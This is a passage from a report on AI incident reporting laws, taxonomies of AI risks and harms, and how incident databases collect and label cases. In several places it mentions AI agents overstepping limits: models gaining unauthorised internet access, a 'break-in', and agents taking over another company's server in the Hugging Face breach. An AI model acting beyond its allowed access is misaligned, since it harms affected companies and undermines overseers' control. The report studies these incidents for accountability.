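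Opponents can point to the burden. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, and a first automated check flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe:

9,200,000 ÷ 4 = 2,300,000

That is 2.3 million flagged records for each serious incident. The flags were signs of internet access, not near misses, so no law would require a company to report them all. But the figure shows how a vague definition of a reportable incident could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

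Companies have reason to write vague incident reports, or not to look very hard for problems. A candid report may describe an unrepaired weakness that criminals could use, and Hoefer observes that it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

California keeps its incident reports confidential. The state can share them with lawmakers, the governor and federal agencies, but they are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Officials may also redact the versions that lawmakers see, according to CalMatters (2025). Confidentiality protects sensitive details, but it also means that other developers cannot learn from the reports and the public cannot check whether companies comply. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said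 in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

GovAI proposes testing a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. The protection could cover only penalties based on the report itself, so victims could still sue over the harm. Regulators could then publish the lessons without naming companies or describing unfixed weaknesses.

The case for requiring reports of near misses is stronger if the requirement is narrow. A rule could cover agents that cross a security boundary or act on outside systems without permission, and exclude the many attempts that a safeguard blocks as intended. Such a rule would cover both the internet access in May and the visa applications.

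Even a well-drafted reporting duty works only if companies notice what their models do. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but Anthropic took about two months to detect the Philadelphia tip and about seven months to find its January break-in. In a September letter, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. A company can know this only if it keeps complete records and searches them regularly.

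## How the main taxonomies sort risks and harms

An editor adding the Hugging Face breach to a database could reasonably classify it as a cyberattack, a loss of control or a failure of supervision. A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. The same case can fall into different categories in different taxonomies because researchers built them for different purposes. Some list risks so developers can prepare for them, while others sort the harms people suffered or the causes of those harms.

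### Taxonomies of risk

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, listed 21 risks of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, held workshops about what could go wrong and then searched the literature for anything they had missed. They grouped the risks into six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
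- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

The researchers also separated *observed* risks, which had already appeared in language models, from *anticipated* risks, which had not but which they thought were likely enough to deserve attention. About half of the risks were anticipated, including fraud, help with writing malicious software and overreliance on chatbots.

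A risk could count as "observed" even if no model had hurt anyone. One observed risk was that bad medical or legal advice would cause material harm. The evidence included a test by medical practitioners in which a chatbot that used GPT-3 agreed that a fictitious patient should kill themselves. The test is good evidence of a hazard.

The "anticipated" label also needs a date, because a risk that was anticipated when a taxonomy was written may since have been observed. Weidinger and colleagues expected this to happen with many risks, and it soon did with some. Hoffmann cites reports that criminals have used ChatGPT to create malicious software and that state-sponsored hackers have used it for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other secrets).

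The MIT AI Risk Repository is a taxonomy made from other taxonomies. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Several frameworks can describe the same danger in different words, so there are fewer than 1,725 distinct dangers.

To build the AI Risk Repository, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number. They then tried to sort the risks with the existing classification that fitted best, and changed its categories whenever a risk did not fit.

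Through this process, the researchers found that the frameworks mixed two kinds of category. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" describes how a risk arises, while "noisy training data" is a specific technical problem. Neither category fits inside the other, so the researchers made two taxonomies.

Their *causal taxonomy* asks three questions about each risk:

- Entity: does a human or an AI system cause it?
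- Intent: is it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option, because the researchers coded every risk as its source presented it, without filling in missing details. In an earlier version with 1,612 risks, they coded 31% as "other" for intent.

Their *domain taxonomy* has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

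1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Users can combine the two taxonomies. If a developer accidentally trains a hiring model on biased records, the risk belongs to domain 1, and its causal labels are human, unintentional and pre-deployment. If an employer instead sets a fair model to reject older applicants, the risk also belongs to domain 1, but it is intentional and post-deployment. Better training data would help with the first problem but not the second.

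### Taxonomies of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms found in them into five types, three of which were already well established in machine learning research. The researchers wanted to help developers who know little about the subject think about whom a product might hurt.

An *allocative harm*, like the one from the US health-care algorithm, occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from a disadvantaged group. A *representational harm* occurs when a system reinforces a demeaning or distorted picture of a group. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. The pictures don't directly deny anyone a job or a medical appointment, so a list of lost resources would omit this harm. But it can lead to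 an allocative harm, for instance if a recruiter comes to share the stereotype.

The third established type, *quality-of-service harm*, occurs when a product works worse for some groups. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition software had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People the software misunderstands have to repeat themselves or change how they talk.

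The remaining two types are much broader. *Interpersonal harm* includes harassment, loss of privacy, loss of control and damage to health. *Social system harm* includes misinformation, damage to democracy, job losses and pollution.

Some of the placements are surprising. Shelby and colleagues put vehicle collisions under interpersonal harm, because that type covers physical health. They put wrongful arrest under social system harm, because it reduces civil liberties, although the person in jail suffers most of it. The two broad types took in 66 and 68 of the themes that the researchers had identified in the literature, compared with 35 for the three established types together:

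(66 + 68) ÷ (66 + 68 + 35) ≈ 79%

This matters little to a developer who uses the taxonomy as a checklist, but it would matter a lot to someone counting incidents, because two categories would probably hold most of them.

Hoffmann and Frase designed CSET's framework for collecting and comparing data. They ask whether a harm is tangible or intangible and whether it occurred or could occur, then suggest narrower categories. Tangible harms are injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harms are harmful content, biased treatment, loss of privacy, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

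Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but a single event can cause both kinds. Hoffmann and Frase use the Dutch benefits scandal as an example. The families' debts were a tangible harm, and the model's use of a second nationality as a warning sign caused an intangible one.

Organisations can add categories to suit their work, as a vehicle repair depot might do to record lost time. CSET's own version for the AI Incident Database keeps only three categories of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment and violations of rights. It has no separate category for psychological harm, so a researcher could not use it to count people distressed by sexual deepfakes.

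AIAAIC's taxonomy is for campaigners, teachers and the general public as well as policymakers and companies. Abercrombie and colleagues based it on earlier taxonomies and AIAAIC's archive, then revised the categories with help from subject experts and tests in which volunteers or paid workers labelled incidents. It has nine broad categories of harm and 69 narrower ones, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). AIAAIC records the technology, its purpose and the sector separately.

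### Taxonomies of cause

Researchers developed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy from the AI Incident Database. It records what a system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. Sidhu and colleagues explain that annotators mark each label "known" or "potential", depending on how confident they are.

For the arrest of Robert Williams, an annotator could mark facial recognition as the system's known goal. The annotator might list distributional bias, meaning skewed data, as only a potential technical failure, because the laboratory tests make bias plausible in his case but don't show that it caused this match.

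These labels let a researcher separate established facts from educated guesses. But a researcher who kept only the "known" labels would mostly be studying companies that publish technical details or whose systems a court or inquiry has examined. Researchers who combine databases can also misread the word "potential", which means in GMF that the cause is uncertain and in AIAAIC's taxonomy that the harm may not have happened.

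Hoffmann's taxonomy covers the people involved as well as technical faults. Hoffmann derived six *mechanisms of harm*, three intentional and three unintentional, from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, and then checked them against a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database.

- *Harm by design*: a developer builds a system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nudes.
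- *AI misuse*: a user does harm with a system that its developer meant for something else. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful fake recordings of celebrities with a commercial voice generator.
- *Attacks on AI systems*: someone hacks or tricks the system itself, for example to get around a chatbot's safeguards.
- *AI failures*: the system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased results. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of recipients.
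- *Failures of human oversight*: people who should catch a mistake do not. Voice recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test for UK visa applicants as suspicious. Reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result.
- *Integration harm*: a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it. A gunshot detector in Chicago sent police on about 70 extra calls a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had phoned for help.

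These categories are meant to identify who could prevent a similar harm. Security measures can reduce misuse and attacks, but they would not have helped in Chicago, where the police department needed to consider how the detector would affect its other work before buying it.

### The seven cases in three taxonomies

The table below classifies the seven cases, with separate rows for the Netherlands and Australia and for sexual images and fraud. Hoffmann and Frase themselves discuss the Dutch scandal, Elaine Herzberg's death and sexual deepfakes. Hoffmann assigns wrongful arrests to AI failures, and crashes involving driver assistance to both AI failures and failures of oversight. The other entries are based on the published definitions, and several are debatable.

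| Case | MIT domain and subdomain | CSET type of harm | Hoffmann's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches | 7, lack of capability or robustness; or 1, unequal performance across groups | Intangible (violation of rights) and tangible (lost income) | AI failure, often with a failure of oversight |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 1, unfair discrimination | Tangible (debt) and intangible (unequal treatment) | AI failure and failure of oversight |
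| Robodebt | 7, lack of capability or robustness | None, because CSET does not count the formula as AI | Integration harm, if it counts as AI |
| US health-care algorithm | 1, unfair discrimination | Intangible (unequal treatment) | AI failure or integration harm |
| Death of Elaine Herzberg | 7, lack of capability or robustness | Tangible (death) | AI failure and failure of oversight |
| Chatbots and suicide | 5, overreliance and unsafe use; or 1, exposure to toxic content | Tangible (death), if there is a direct link | AI failure |
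| Grok's sexual images | 4, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Intangible (psychological harm and damage to reputation) | Misuse |
| Arup fraud | 4, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Tangible (financial loss) | Misuse or harm by design |
| Hugging Face breach | 7, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | Tangible (cost of repairs) and intangible (stolen code) | AI failure and failure of oversight |

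MIT puts Grok's images and the Arup fraud in the same subdomain, which covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over somebody else. Its definition mentions both impersonation for money and "humiliating or sexual imagery". CSET's main division is based on whether an outsider could verify the harm. It separates the two cases because an accountant can confirm that Arup lost US$25 million, but nobody can directly observe a woman's humiliation.

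Each grouping suits a different study. The MIT label would help someone investigating how people abuse image and voice generators, but not someone adding up financial losses, because many incidents under it involve no money.

The health-care algorithm is harder to classify. Because Black patients received worse treatment, the MIT taxonomy files it under discrimination whether or not the software worked properly. Hoffmann's classification depends on whether it did. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, and the harm came from using those predictions to measure need. That makes it integration harm, which results from using a working system for an unsuitable purpose, although the case also seems to fit AI failure because Hoffmann includes biased output in that category.

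Which label fits depends on whether one thinks the system was supposed to predict costs or find the sickest patients. "Integration harm" is the more useful label because it points to a better remedy. Someone who read "AI failure" might only ask the developer for more accurate predictions. A hospital that assessed the algorithm's likely effects before using it might have asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

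### Overlapping categories and single labels

Several cells in the table contain two labels because the categories overlap. The MIT subdomain for toxic content includes advice and encouragement, so a chatbot's dangerous reply to a suicidal user could go there, or under overreliance if the user had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Grok's images of children also fit two subdomains, since one definition lists child sexual abuse material and another lists sexual imagery.

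Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy's categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be detailed enough to be informative. CSET's division into tangible and intangible harm nearly meets the first two criteria, but it gives little detail, because it puts a scraped knee and a plane crash in the same category.

One solution is to make annotators choose a single label. The AI Incident Database seems to do this with the MIT causal taxonomy. According to the database's *MIT* page, software labelled the main cause as AI in 699 incidents, as human in 281 and as "other" in 8. The figures for cause, intent and timing each add up to 988, so each incident apparently has exactly one label per question.

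A single label works badly for Elaine Herzberg's death, because the software, the operator and Uber's decisions all contributed to it. If the case is labelled only "AI" or only "human", people searching for the other kind of cause will miss it.

Hoffmann allows several mechanisms for each incident, which keeps this information but makes the totals harder to read. Suppose that a database contains 100 crashes. The software failed in 80 of them and the driver failed to supervise it in 60, so both things happened in 40:

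80 + 60 − 100 = 40

It is better to let annotators give an incident several labels, even though the two shares then add up to 140%, which could confuse a reader who expects a pie chart. If annotators could give only one label and always chose the software when both applied, the number of recorded supervision failures would fall from 60 to 20, and someone who relied on that figure might decide that driver monitoring was not worth the money. If a chart needs one label per incident, annotators can mark one of them as the main cause under a published rule.

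Annotators also need a way to record that an answer is unknown. In 48 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's sample, the available information did not show whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or used one that a developer had built to do harm. Hoffmann reports these incidents separately. The Arup fraud would belong with them, because the public accounts do not identify the software the criminals used.

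When intent is unclear, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is fair to developers, whose private discussions outsiders cannot see, but it also makes deliberate harm look rarer than it is. Classifying harm only as intentional or unintentional can also hide important differences. In Robodebt, for example, officials went ahead with income averaging after government lawyers had warned that it might be unlawful. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum that includes recklessness and suggests that future versions could use more than two levels.

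### Categories that go out of date

A taxonomy that sorts incidents by technology can become outdated quickly. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of one designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most new incidents would now end up under "other".

Adding a category solves this problem but makes it harder to compare years. The current MIT taxonomy has a subdomain for *multi-agent risks*, which arise when AI systems interact. The version on the AI Incident Database has 23 subdomains and lacks this one. The Hugging Face breach, in which about 700 agents took part and many exchanged messages, would fit the new subdomain well. If the database added the subdomain but applied it only to new reports, its data would show no multi-agent incidents before the change, even if earlier reports described some.

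The editors could avoid this by relabelling old incidents, which takes fairly little work when software assigns the labels. They would also need to keep the old labels with a version number, so that others could still check research that used them.

Categories of harm tend to last longer because a death or a lost wage means much the same whatever technology was involved. That is a good reason for AIAAIC to leave technology out of its harm categories. But harms can still take forms that older lists don't mention. A taxonomy from 2010 might have included harassment, but it probably would not have mentioned a chatbot that publicly posts fake images of strangers undressed.

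### Risk categories applied to past events

Researchers used the MIT taxonomies to sort risks before applying them to incidents, and some categories do not transfer well. "Competitive dynamics", "governance failure" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" describe conditions rather than events. A model can have a dangerous capability for years without an incident, and weak regulation can contribute to thousands of incidents without being the most visible feature of any of them. An annotator who has to choose one subdomain will usually classify the incident by the fraud or crash involved, so a low count for "governance failure" is poor evidence that governance is working.

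The question about timing helps developers decide when to act on a risk, but for an incident it could mean either when the flaw arose or when the harm occurred. The health-care algorithm's flaw arose before deployment, when its developer chose to predict costs, but patients lost their places after deployment.

In the incident data, 958 of the 988 labels are "post-deployment". This is unsurprising because a system usually has to be in use before it can hurt anyone, but it means the label distinguishes very few incidents from the rest.

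The Hugging Face breach is an exception. It would probably count as pre-deployment, because Slattery and colleagues define deployment as use of a product by end users, not just developers, and OpenAI was still testing the model mainly responsible. Someone who saw only that label might assume the problem had stayed inside OpenAI, but the agents had taken over another company's server.

Incident databases can still use risk categories, and using the same ones as risk lists lets researchers check whether a predicted danger has occurred. But the databases should also record details that a list of risks does not need, such as whether and when the harm happened and whether the victim had any connection to the developer.

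### One standard or several

Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is much less of a problem than having several definitions of an incident. A legal definition determines what a company must report, so conflicting definitions create conflicting duties. Taxonomies of cause and of harm create no such conflict. A regulator deciding which company must change its product needs to know what caused an incident, and a fund that compensates victims needs to know what harm the incident did.

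The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies together and makes each one's contributors responsible for it, according to its *List of taxonomies*. The drawback is that labelling incidents under several taxonomies takes a lot of work. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of the three to the whole database, so a researcher who wants both the cause and the harm can use only the incidents labelled for both.

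Taxonomies much narrower than these may also be useful. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that general lists, including those of Weidinger and Shelby, are valuable overviews but too broad for judging a particular product. Invented facts may be a high risk when someone asks a model about politics but a low risk when someone asks it for a short story. A company that checked products for both uses against the same list could spend its time on the wrong problems.

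The argument for one standard is that people cannot combine information if they use the same words differently. Slattery and colleagues found this problem throughout the literature on AI risk. Inconsistent terms can also burden companies, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their risks and keep the records up to date. A bank that buys software from ten suppliers could compare the risks much more easily if all ten described them the same way.

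Golpayegani and colleagues have built an *ontology* for this purpose, a vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them in a form that computers can process. One part describes an AI system, its use and its risks, and another supplies terms from the AI Act and international standards. A regulator could search records written in this vocabulary for every hiring system whose documents mention a risk of discrimination. Most other taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, and the MIT repository is a set of spreadsheets.

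The researchers have since merged their work into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, an existing standard set of terms for EU data law. A company could therefore use the same terms in its AI records and its privacy records.

It is also hard to settle on a standard now because regulators could soon need to revise it. Golpayegani and colleagues had to follow seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, and the EU amended it again in July 2026. The official technical standards that should explain the Act's requirements are late, so the researchers relied on international standards that they expect the EU to adopt.

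Another objection is that a list directs attention to whatever is on it. Shelby and colleagues warn that their own taxonomy could limit developers' imagination. They based it on academic research, which they note mostly reflects European and North American views. A voluntary checklist can also have this effect, but a compulsory one would impose the same blind spots on everyone.

The best compromise is to record the same facts about every case and let researchers apply whichever taxonomy suits their question. Each record could state what happened and when, which system was involved, who was harmed, how much money they lost and how strong the evidence is. Hoffmann and Frase propose something similar for CSET's framework. Organisations would adapt the categories but document every change, so that others could trace the adapted categories back to a common core.

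A category in one taxonomy can be converted to a category in another only if the first fits entirely inside the second. For example, a database that records "stolen wages" and "stolen savings" can merge them into "financial loss". The MIT label that covers both Grok's images and the Arup fraud can't be converted this way, because only some of the incidents under it involve lost money. Somebody would have to reclassify each case individually, which is possible only if the database kept the facts along with the label.

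## How incident databases collect and label reports

A human editor decides whether a news story becomes an incident record in the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's monitor uses software to make that selection. The OECD's total is about ten times larger, partly because the two methods separate incidents differently.

### How a Reuters story became Incident 1576

On 3 February 2026, Reuters reported that a federal judge in Kansas had fined lawyers for a patent company a combined $12,000. The lawyers had filed documents with quotations and case citations that AI had invented. The story is the only report attached to Incident 1576 in the AI Incident Database.

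Someone who submits a story like this enters its web address, headline, author, date and full text. Under the guide by Atherton and McGregor, an editor then checks that the story describes a specific event that involved AI and caused or nearly caused harm, and that the database does not already include the event. A second article about the same fine, or news of a later ruling in the case, would join Incident 1576 as another report, because only a new event gets a new number.

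The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then records who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. The entry for Incident 1576 lists ChatGPT and three broader classes of system, including chatbots. Its title describes the citations as "court-identified", so readers can see that the court attributed them to AI.

The record gives the incident date as 7 July 2025. This is presumably the day someone filed the faulty document, which is the date the guide recommends for court cases. Reuters reported the fine seven months later, and the incident got its number between May and July 2026. It therefore appears under 2025 in a chart of when incidents happened and under 2026 in a chart of when editors added them.

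### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor has no editor reading each story. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process, which runs every day:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events concern AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
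3. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets. It writes a title and summary and adds labels such as the type of harm, its severity and the country.
5. Software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

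OECD's *Mississippi Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026) is a record from 9 June about four lawyers whom a federal judge punished. It includes a machine-written explanation of why the event qualifies. The AI Incident Database appears to list the same case as Incident 1533, dated 5 November 2025. If so, the two databases put one event in different years.

The automated process handles events that are only one to four days old. But the OECD does not independently verify the news articles, and a model's mistake can go straight into the public record.

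### Why the OECD's total is ten times larger

The newest record in the AI Incident Database on 21 September 2026 was Incident 1697. The number of incidents is probably slightly lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicate records. A week earlier, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards:

17,629 ÷ 1,697 ≈ 10

AIAAIC's archive is much closer in size to the AI Incident Database. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive has more than 2,000 incidents. AIAAIC's records also describe what triggered the news coverage and how organisations responded.

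The OECD includes hazards in its total, and many of them are only warnings. Eight of the 17 newest records in mid-September were hazards. In one, China's minister of state security warned about foreign spies using AI, and in another, a United Nations official called for regulation. The AI Incident Database would not normally assign an incident number to a general warning.

Hazards explain at most part of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, charts the OECD's incidents without its hazards. These incidents averaged 326 a month in the six months to January 2026. That rate would produce about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's 362 for 2025.

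Duplicate records add to the OECD's total. Two records from 12 September seem to describe the same announcement. One is about AI leaders calling for slower development, and the other is about Anthropic and OpenAI committing to it. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate record. Court cases and investigations can stay in the news for years, so a single harm could produce many records.

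Stories that combine several events have a similar effect. A record from 14 September mixed break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with warnings from industry leaders about cyber weapons. The monitor labelled it a new incident and gave its location as Israel. The AI Incident Database had already recorded the Hugging Face breach as Incident 1604.

The monitor also labels some stories as new incidents when the AI Incident Database would not. One was about how Iowa would spend money from a settlement with Meta. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a settlement is a later stage of an earlier event. Another described how researchers showed that AI tools could help match voters in the US state of Georgia to their ballots. Under the guide, a demonstration like this is an issue unless somebody exploits the weakness.

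Without the eight hazards, the composite story and these two records, six of the 17 remain. If that share held for the whole monitor, its total would be

17,629 × 6/17 ≈ 6,200

or nearly four times the AI Incident Database's. This is a rough estimate from three days of news, and the OECD used different software before November 2024. But it suggests that broader coverage also explains a substantial part of the gap. The monitor searches news in many languages, and software can process far more stories than a few editors can.

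The databases overlap, so adding their totals counts some incidents more than once. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from the three archives without removing duplicates. That was reasonable for their study of how organisations respond to incidents, but 9,705 is the number of entries, not of separate events.

### The yearly counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, a rise of 55%. There is no full count for 2026 yet. Editors added 109 incidents from February to April, 148 from May to July, and about 79 more by 21 September:

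109 + 148 + 79 = 336

Many of these incidents happened before 2026. Of the 148 that Atherton listed, 91 are dated 2026, 41 are dated 2025, 12 are from earlier years and four have no date. One record from September covers a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local television station reported in 2022.

Stanford HAI notes that the totals for past years keep changing. If its counts go by incident date, the 41 late additions alone would raise the 2025 figure from 362 to 403. The count for the most recent year will therefore usually be too low at first, so a small fall would not be good evidence that incidents had become rarer.

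The increase from 2024 to 2025 is too large to attribute to delays in adding records, but it could partly reflect greater news coverage of AI. The OECD's monthly count of incidents has risen sharply, but the OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Calculating a rate of harm would also require data on how much people used AI, which neither figure includes.

### Fifteen incidents from Kosovo

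Fifteen of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. None of the 148 titles mentions France or Germany. Atherton explains that reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election led to a closer look at local news and then a search for older cases.

That search changed the apparent pattern of incidents. Fourteen of the 15 are among the 25 incidents that Atherton groups as political influence operations. Without them, this group would have 11 incidents and fall from second largest of the ten groups to joint sixth. Someone who looked only at the chart might mistake one editor's extra searching for a surge in political deepfakes.

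The search still improved the database. Before the search, people outside Kosovo could easily have missed these cases, and a low count would have been just as misleading.

Editors also affect counts when they decide where one incident ends and another begins. Two sets of reportedly AI-made videos showing Kosovo voters at airports, one supporting the politician Albin Kurti and the other opposing him, have separate incident numbers. The Dutch benefits scandal, which affected tens of thousands of families, has a single incident number. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe how difficult it is to choose between one record for a scandal like this and one for each family.

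There is often no correct number of records for a case. Splitting the Dutch case into thousands of records would overwhelm every other kind of harm in the database, and many of those records would contain almost no detail. It is better to keep one record and add the number of people affected, if someone has established it.

### Languages and news coverage

The AI Incident Database is skewed towards events that reached English-language media and got a lot of attention, according to Stanford HAI. Atherton and McGregor also expect wealthy countries and prominent companies to be overrepresented. They say harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration, such as the bias in a US health-care algorithm, are easier to miss.

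The OECD's monitor reduces the language problem, but it still depends on journalists. If no news outlet reports a wrongful benefit decision in a small town, the software won't find it. The monitor also chooses articles for its summaries partly by how highly their outlets rank in each country, so details from a local paper may not reach the record.

Language models may also make more mistakes with some languages. Popchanovska and colleagues used one model to extract companies' responses from news articles and another to check a sample of 375 extracted statements. About 87% were faithful to the article, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. The OECD's models do a different task, but they could have the same weakness. A monitor that covers many languages should be tested for accuracy in each.

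### How well two experts agreed

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of whether models can do this as consistently as people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm for each one. They also classified the incidents under four other taxonomies, including the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

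The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels. MIT compared these with the labels from eight language models, including the one the tracker was already using.

For severity, the two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on a scale called *quadratic weighted kappa*. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative score means less. The measure squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. It then compares the average squared distance with the average expected if the same ratings were paired at random:

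kappa = 1 − observed average ÷ average expected by chance

A score of 0.31 does not mean that the reviewers gave the same rating 31% of the time. Suppose that two people each make 100 ratings and give a 3, for serious harm, to ten of them and a 0 to the rest. They choose the same four serious cases but disagree about the other six that each of them picked. They give the same rating in 88 cases and differ by three points in 12, so the observed average is 12 × 9 ÷ 100 = 1.08. If their ratings were paired at random, they would differ in 18 cases on average, which gives 18 × 9 ÷ 100 = 1.62. Then

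kappa = 1 − 1.08/1.62 ≈ 0.33

The reviewers agree on most ratings because most are 0, but they often disagree about which harms are serious. MIT's reviewers may have had a similar problem, since most incidents involve only a few of the ten types of harm.

On severity, the causal taxonomy and the seven broad risk domains, several models agreed with the final labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is a low bar for severity, where a conventional scale describes the reviewers' agreement as only "fair". The comparison also favours the models. Suppose each reviewer independently chooses the right category 80% of the time. They will both be right in only

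0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of cases, and they will seldom make the same mistake if there are many categories. If their discussion then produces the correct answer, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match it in 80% of cases. It would easily beat the human baseline without being better than either reviewer.

The models did worst on the EU's risk levels, where four of the eight had negative scores. MIT asked Claude Opus 4.6 to examine the models' mistakes and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. But MIT tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed cases for a fairer test.

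### What ten incidents can show

Ten incidents are too few to rank the models. If a model matches the final label on eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. The 100 severity ratings are also little better than a small sample, because the same two people rated the same ten cases. One vague news report could have caused several of their disagreements.

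The test gives a good reason not to rely on one person's severity rating, and so does CSET's experience. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but did not remove them, partly because people's cultural and personal experiences differ.

A consistent model can still mislabel incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, but it could be repeating the same mistake. Totals may be more reliable than individual labels if the errors go in both directions. On the EU's risk levels, 43% of the models' errors were too high and 57% too low, so they would partly cancel out in an average. Someone investigating a particular incident should still read the original reports.

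A larger study could measure agreement much more precisely. It would need several reviewers and perhaps a few hundred incidents, with enough serious cases to show whether reviewers can tell a serious harm from a very serious one.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

A judge can easily check whether a cited case exists, but proving that AI invented a fake one is harder. Court filings therefore show clearly how databases handle uncertainty about AI involvement.

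Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI made up. According to Vaquill, it had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list does not try to cover every fake citation, as Charlotin explains in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, and it leaves out fakes that no court noticed.

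Charlotin's list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). That is almost 90 new cases a month, and the average since then has been about 150 a month. Lawyers are probably using AI more, but courts are probably also checking citations more carefully. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it would also have uncovered more cases from 2023 and 2024. But if a judge did not check the citations in 2023, there was no decision about them for Charlotin to find later.

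The AI Incident Database includes only a small share of these cases. Eleven of the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026 concern false citations or quotations in legal proceedings. If Charlotin's list grew by about 450 in those three months, the share is

11 ÷ 450 ≈ 2%

The AI Incident Database therefore misses most cases even of a harm that courts document in writing. It probably undercounts incidents by much more than the gap between its total and the OECD monitor's suggests.

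### How courts decide that AI was involved

The clearest evidence of AI use is a lawyer's admission, but some admissions are vague. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists the AI tool as unidentified in the case of a Florida lawyer who told a disciplinary committee that he "may have used artificial intelligence". A federal court suspended him for a year.

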